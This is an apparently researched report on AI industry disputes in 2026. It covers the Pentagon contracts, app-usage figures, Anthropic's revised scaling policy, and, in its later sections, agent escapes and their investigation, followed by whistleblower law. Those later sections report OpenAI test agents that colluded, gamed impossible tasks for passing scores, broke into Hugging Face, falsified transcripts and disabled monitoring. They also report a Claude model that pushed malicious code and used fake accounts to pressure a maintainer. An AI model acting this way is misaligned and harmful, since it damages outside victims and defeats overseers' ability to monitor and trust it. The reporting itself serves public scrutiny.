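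On 2 March, Altman admitted that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and said OpenAI shouldn't have rushed it out. The company published an amendment the same day. The new wording barred the military from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home and explicitly covered commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

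The amendment addressed Amodei's main example, though "intentionally" leaves room to argue about surveillance that the military calls incidental. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered, according to TechRadar. On 28 February, OpenAI had said it was confident that the deal could not enable mass surveillance of Americans. The deal needed extra wording two days later, which is a reason to give less weight to OpenAI's next such assurance.

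### Staff at OpenAI and Google

The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's two limits. Staff at Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands. The word "continue" suggests the signatories thought their leaders were already refusing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported an early count of more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google.

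By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, and employees of both companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had also left over the controversy.

The protests did not stop Google from making its own Pentagon deal that spring. Fortune (2026) reported in May that about a thousand people had signed a letter against military use of the company's AI, compared with more than 3,000 who signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven. One person told Fortune that Google had responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Fewer people may have signed the letter partly because it had become harder for staff to organise.

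### What the app data show

The most widely quoted figure came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days.

A 295% rise means that 3.95 times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of removals, so the percentage does not show how many people left. It also excludes people who installed the app that day, so it does not measure net loss.

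The 9% average daily change probably reflects removals going up and down, because growth of 9% every day would have made them 13 times as high after a month. A number that rises by half one day and falls by a third the next ends up where it started, but its average daily change is about 8%. In Sensor Tower's longer comparison, which is more reliable, average daily removals from 28 February to 3 March were three times the average for the previous 30 days.

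| Change from the day before, United States | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's two increases together roughly doubled its downloads from Thursday to Saturday. ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% over the weekend but were only 2% lower than the week before, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip.

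ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so a large percentage gain for Claude could reflect only a small percentage loss for ChatGPT. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

The boycott campaign was also small relative to ChatGPT's user base. QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had pledged to delete the app by 5 March, according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). Even if everyone had kept the pledge, ChatGPT would have lost about one in 600 of its roughly 900 million weekly users.

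### Whether the shift lasted

Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, tracks each chatbot's share of daily mobile users in the United States. ChatGPT's share was falling well before the dispute. It dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, and most of the lost share went to Google's Gemini, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Month | ChatGPT's share | Claude's share |
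|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| May | not given | about 17% |
| July | not given | 16.6% |
| August | not given | 14.4% |

ChatGPT lost about three percentage points in March, the first full month after the Pentagon deal, but it had lost about the same in February. Apptopia found that ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March. The monthly figures show little sign that the boycott sped up ChatGPT's decline.

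Claude's gain is much clearer. Its daily users rose 167% in March. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that by August its downloads were 57% below their March peak and its daily users 12.4% below their June peak, but its market share was still more than three times its February level. Apptopia had by then added Meta AI to the market it measured, which lowers every other app's share, so the comparison, if anything, understates Claude's gain.

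Many of Claude's new users seem to have kept ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. But in July, Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. For the three other pairs of chatbots it examined, people spent more time with their old chatbot after trying a new one.

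Claude's paid subscriptions also more than doubled in early 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which cites Indagari's analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers. The steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, so much of it preceded OpenAI's deal. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that Indagari put the growth in paying consumers since January at 75%. Unless the two figures count different things, Claude had lost some of its early gain. Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT lost subscribers.

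Worldwide, ChatGPT had reached 1 billion monthly users by early June, according to The American Bazaar.

### Anthropic's revised safety framework

On 24 February, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the published rules for what it will test and do as its models grow more dangerous. The 2023 version committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their capabilities. News reports said that Anthropic had dropped this commitment, and the new text largely supports those reports.

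Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every rival, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise would apply in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic itself also judges whether the conditions hold.

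The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. They also note that the revision did not weaken any protections already in place. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

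Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action had been slow, and that it might not be able to meet the highest requirements on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

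Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to report regularly on the risks of its models and keep a public list of safety goals. Anthropic still sets the goals and grades its own progress, and it has to submit the reports to outside review only in limited circumstances.

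The revision angered people who had relied on the old policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it a broken promise that would make future commitments harder to believe, though he credited Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to decide whether to pause. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saying Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not honour.

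### One limit kept, another relaxed

Anthropic gained users the same week it weakened its best-known safety promise, probably partly because the two decisions reached different audiences. The framework's critics had followed it for years, but few people downloading Claude are likely to have read it. Surveillance of Americans is also easier to picture than a pause in training that had never happened.

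The refusal was also a costly signal, like Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with other military contractors. It could have expected some good publicity, but hardly enough to make up for those risks. The promise to pause had never required it to give up anything comparable. As thezvi argued, there is more hope for a developer that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later.

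OpenAI's decision to sign made Anthropic look better by comparison. If both companies had refused or both had signed, users would have had less reason to prefer one to the other. But Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, said Amodei had "caused this mess" by overselling AI to the government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

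The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic can resist a powerful customer, but the revision shows that it will change its own rules under pressure from competitors. The revision matters more for judging whether the company would hold back a dangerous model, because the pressure against doing so would come from competition.

### Conduct, politics or publicity

The order of events helps show what users were reacting to. Claude's downloads jumped 37% on Friday, before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal. Those users were probably responding to Anthropic's refusal, to Trump's attack on the company, or to seeing Claude in the news. ChatGPT removals surged on Saturday, after the deal, and publicity is a poor explanation for people deleting an app they already use.

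Some users complained that Altman had supported Anthropic's stand and then signed a deal of his own, which is an accusation about his integrity. Others gave political reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that people on social media cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. The United States also attacked Iran on the Saturday when removals surged, so some people may have been protesting against the war or the president, but app data do not record users' motives or party.

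Claude had also been rising for other reasons. It was 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and climbed to 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. EMARKETER attributed Claude's subscriber growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute. The new products probably helped Anthropic keep users who first came because of the news.

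Google's Pentagon deal is a rough comparison. Gemini's daily users kept rising through May, according to Apptopia, so working with the military was evidently not enough to drive many users away. But Google had not signed its deal within hours of the government punishing a rival, and its chief executive had not just endorsed that rival's refusal.

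## Agent break-ins, an outside investigation and three dismissals, June to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Outsiders depended largely on OpenAI to learn what had gone wrong because the break-in began inside its own test environment, whereas critics of the Pentagon deal could read parts of the contract. OpenAI let outside investigators in at the end of July. Two months later it dismissed the researcher who had been their technical contact, along with two colleagues.

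The break-in was a fault in OpenAI's technology, but it happened during a test, not in a product customers were using. It therefore raised questions from the start about the company's conduct, such as how carefully it had run the test and how much it told people afterwards.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. Outside investigators later dated the start of the attack to 11 July, ten days before the announcement. They did not examine when OpenAI noticed the attack, so it is unclear whether the company was slow to disclose it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. The investigators looked only at late June to mid-July, so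 their work neither confirms nor rules this out.

In early August, OpenAI said in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, that there had also been earlier incidents during training and that its own infrastructure had been compromised after the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 August the company published a technical report and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

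These disclosures count in OpenAI's favour, though not equally. Hugging Face, the victim, could have gone public itself, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping the July attack secret. Outsiders would have found it much harder to discover the incidents in training or the damage to OpenAI's own systems. The Black Hat talk is therefore better evidence of candour than the first announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
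|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Early August | Earlier incidents in training, and a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical account and planned safeguards | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The number of agents involved, their apparent motive and their tampering with records | Outside investigators |
| Early October | Agents in use inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI |
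| 16 November | An allegation that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | California |

OpenAI also said the July incident had not affected customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but anyone who read only OpenAI's could easily have concluded that nobody's data was involved.

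### Anthropic and the British test

Anthropic had its own incident in July, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

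Anthropic did not play down what its model had done. But a government institute had run the test and held the evidence, so Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident quiet. Its frankness is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than if it had found and reported the incident alone. The institute was not neutral either, because it had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

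The institute also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or merely better at recognising a test. A company seeking to reassure the public could have quoted only the lower attack rate.

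### What METR's investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

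The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back in August after they asked how it had compiled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. This was far too much for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

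They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions.

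According to Wijk and colleagues, the intruding agents were mainly trying to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had concluded that they were trying to get the answers. Guarding the answers more closely might therefore not have prevented the attack. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so anyone who uses such records to check a developer's account has to allow for falsification.

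METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it can't show whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings or how well they responded. The terms of the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

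OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of METR's terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR protected itself with a statement on the first page that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The statement worked rather like the canaries proposed for former OpenAI staff, because METR could have changed or withheld it if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important.

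METR also depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this pressure affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings and still suspect that the praise for OpenAI's cooperation is a little generous.

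A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR sets a much higher standard for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR also sees a use for quicker, narrower investigations that establish basic facts, such as its work at OpenAI.

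The invitation had some value despite its limits, because OpenAI gave outsiders unedited records of a serious failure while its own inquiry was still going on. On 12 September, Altman went further and publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While METR was at work, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

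The two sides may disagree mostly about what to call the arrangement. OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying AI that improves itself. Outsiders would like to know who can say that a model is too dangerous to release, and whether that person is also responsible for getting products out.

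Spreading the work across teams could help, because engineers can fail to act on a central team's warnings, and specialists who sit with the people building a model may notice problems sooner. In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model after deciding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so some check was evidently working. But staff may have done the relevant tests before the change, so the delay is poor evidence that the new arrangement works.

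If the Financial Times is right, Preparedness was the fourth safety or mission team OpenAI had closed since 2024. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, had also left the company by August. Because of that history, many people were ready to believe the report before OpenAI replied. TNW admitted it should have asked the company for comment before publishing.

OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the team's closure as fact and omits OpenAI's denial. A researcher who used the database to judge OpenAI's record would treat a disputed claim as settled.

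### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) described early reports suggesting that some of the material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

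The three (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies. Each also posted an account on social media.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Their account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
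| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email; she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |
| Mikita Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour; seeking agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

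Wang's case depends on details that outsiders lack. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, that she opened a sensitive one by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes. If that is accurate, the fault was mainly the IT department's. If she had opened several messages or passed one on, OpenAI would have had a much better case. Records of her requests to the IT department and of which messages she opened could settle most of this, but only OpenAI has them.

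The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

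The two sides contradict each other most directly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They also said their conduct was within the working norms of the time, which is slightly different from saying that it complied with every written policy. In a crisis, people may get used to sharing material quickly while an older rule still forbids it. Both accounts could then be true, because the three could have broken a rule by doing what colleagues had been doing with their managers' approval.

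OpenAI had legitimate reasons to be strict. Details of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors, and The Information had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind the company's Astra model. The three deny leaking it and point out that the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason to believe them, but not proof. They also deny a rumour that they shared a board-level memo. OpenAI has not publicly alleged this, and the three say nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

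Employers rarely publish the evidence behind a dismissal, partly for legal reasons, so withholding it does not show that OpenAI's case was weak. But OpenAI was asking staff and outsiders to accept an accusation without evidence, as the board had done in November 2023. This time the accused were three researchers rather than a chief executive whose removal threatened a share sale, so the absence of a similar revolt is weak evidence that staff accepted the accusation. OpenAI could have published the policies without discussing any individual, so that others could judge whether the policies were clear.

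Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. That would be the most damaging explanation, but he was inferring the motive and had just lost his job. Korbak makes the narrower claim that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, for a reason concerning METR. OpenAI gave him this explanation only orally, so outsiders have no document to check.

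The dismissals could weaken future investigations even if they were justified. METR depended on OpenAI's employees to answer questions, find transcripts and explain them. An employee who takes over that work knows that the last contact lost his job, but not exactly what he did wrong, so the safest response is to share less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access.

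It is unclear how many colleagues shared these fears. The three had already left when they wrote that staff were afraid to speak, and presumably heard mostly from people who sympathised with them. Wang's views, at least, had support within OpenAI. She had coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. She saw the dismissals as a warning to those employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

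Among people who work on AI safety, the dismissals probably damaged trust in OpenAI more than the break-in did. METR's investigators had praised the company in August for being forthcoming about a serious failure. Even after losing their jobs, the three dismissed employees counted the investigation and OpenAI's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. OpenAI had earned some credit by letting people examine its mistake, but the dismissals gave those people reason to doubt that its staff could safely help with another investigation. This judgement rests on the views of a few well-informed people, since no survey compared opinions within the field before and after the dismissals.

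### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding commitments on safety and security. By early September 2026 he was investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

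*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. He alleged that the company had ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices. METR's terms had excluded these matters. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim normally used against conduct that harms a whole community.

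The most specific allegation, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, is that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most a third of them. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may have found them later. But OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, so readers of its reports could not tell whether the 27 were typical.

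Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it, citing its October report that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a research paper a month later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues had warned that disclosure carries this risk, and METR's investigators had also worried about discouraging disclosure. But a company should still be held responsible for a failure it has partly described, and the allegation about the 80 incidents concerns what OpenAI left out.

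OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives his argument some support. It reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that they could contain their agents, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The fact that other laboratories face the same technical difficulty is also no defence to the separate charge that OpenAI misled the public.

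California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 for both defendants. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

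The order of events suggests that the dismissals did not cause the lawsuit. Bonta's investigation was under way weeks beforehand, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, the day before the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals. Neither Boone nor Xinhua lists them among the allegations. The attack and OpenAI's statements about its safeguards evidently hurt the company more with the attorney general than its treatment of the researchers did. But harm to users had led more states to act. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children, given dangerous medical advice or encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

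## How lawmakers responded, from the 2024 letters to the Coxon resignation

The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI in the summer of 2024 relied on newspaper reports and set a deadline they could not enforce, whereas California's attorney general could subpoena the company before suing it. The members' letters are still the best evidence of why they acted, because they stated their reasons in them.

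### The letters of 2024

On 22 July 2024, four Democratic senators and an independent wrote to Sam Altman about "recent reports" on OpenAI's safety and employment practices, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They footnoted articles on the safety team's resignations, the Right to Warn letter, the complaint to the SEC, the rushed testing of GPT-4o and a hack of the company. They wrote that the public needed to be able to trust OpenAI's systems, and that this included "its fidelity to its public promises and mission". Of their 12 questions, six concerned promises or the treatment of staff, and none concerned a particular fault in a product.

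Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said the company would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company, not one team. On that reading, giving the Superalignment team too little computing power did not break the promise.

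The senators had also asked whether OpenAI could still punish critics by shutting them out of share sales. Kwon repeated that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question. OpenAI had already opened the sales to former staff in June, so it seems to have had a good answer that it did not give.

Citing the SEC complaint, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley wrote the next day that he was worried OpenAI's agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. Any such request would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. His aides had asked for records twice in July, but OpenAI had not provided them, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An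 OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had voided non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees", but Kwon's letter, a day earlier, had kept the exception for mutual agreements.

The most detailed letter came on 8 August from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan. Warren and Trahan (2024) cited the 2023 board crisis, the exit agreements and Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. They asked how many reports staff had made to the company's new hotline, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook allowed something that a severance agreement forbade. The last question mattered because OpenAI had answered complaints about its contracts by pointing to its policies.

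Warren and Trahan wrote that the former employees' revelations showed that "robust whistleblower protections are especially necessary in the AI sector". No lawmaker has linked a revelation to a proposed law more directly in writing. But the two had already introduced three whistleblower bills for other fields, and Grassley had campaigned against restrictive agreements for more than a decade. The revelations gave all three a new example of a problem they already cared about. The letters don't show that anyone who had trusted OpenAI changed their mind.

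### Former insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, William Saunders, and former employees of Google and Meta. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, recalled Altman assuring him in his office that there would be safeguards, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. With insiders, he said, "we start to test those promises". Both senators treated former staff as more credible than the companies' leaders.

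Saunders had refused to explain his resignation in February, while OpenAI's ban on criticism was in force. In September, he told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He also alleged that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. The company's records could confirm or refute this allegation, so it was more useful to investigators than his loss of faith.

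Toner said launch dates determined how much safety work a company could fit in. She and Saunders asked for outside testing of models and legal protection for whistleblowers.

The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal and Hawley already had a plan to license developers and create an oversight body, and they used the witnesses to build support for it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told the witnesses that the American people didn't understand them, "and frankly, many times, neither do I".

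### Laws for insiders

The Right to Warn signatories had complained that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts. California's SB 53 and a federal bill also cover some dangers that are not illegal, while the European Union's rules cover only breaches of EU law.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | European Union rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In committee in July 2026 | Cover the EU's AI Act from August 2026 |
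| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and people who help them |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
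| Who may receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers with power to act | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| Remedies for retaliation | Court orders and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation | Remedies and penalties set by each member state |

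SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report such risks internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks the law's transparency rules. Late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Someone who forecasts AI progress, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, might not qualify for protection.

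Grassley introduced the federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 15 May 2025, with Hawley and Schatz among the co-sponsors. All three had questioned OpenAI or heard from its former staff in 2024. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that they needed such a law. Bullock and Arnold support the bill, but the sponsors' earlier letters are consistent with their account.

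The federal bill addresses the exit agreements most directly in a clause saying that the rights it creates "may not be waived or altered by any contract". But those rights cover only reports to officials or managers, so a company could still make departing employees promise not to criticise it in a newspaper. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers already allowed complaints to government agencies, so the clause would have changed less than it seems to. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill meets the Right to Warn letter's first demand, that companies stop banning public criticism about risks.

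In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found other gaps in the bill. It would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but would not clearly stop the company from using the agreement to discourage reports. The bill does not mention equity among its remedies, though equity gave OpenAI's threat its force. Staff of outside evaluators, such as METR, would have no protection if they reported the developer whose models they were testing. An employee would also have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, and "appropriately respond" has no settled meaning.

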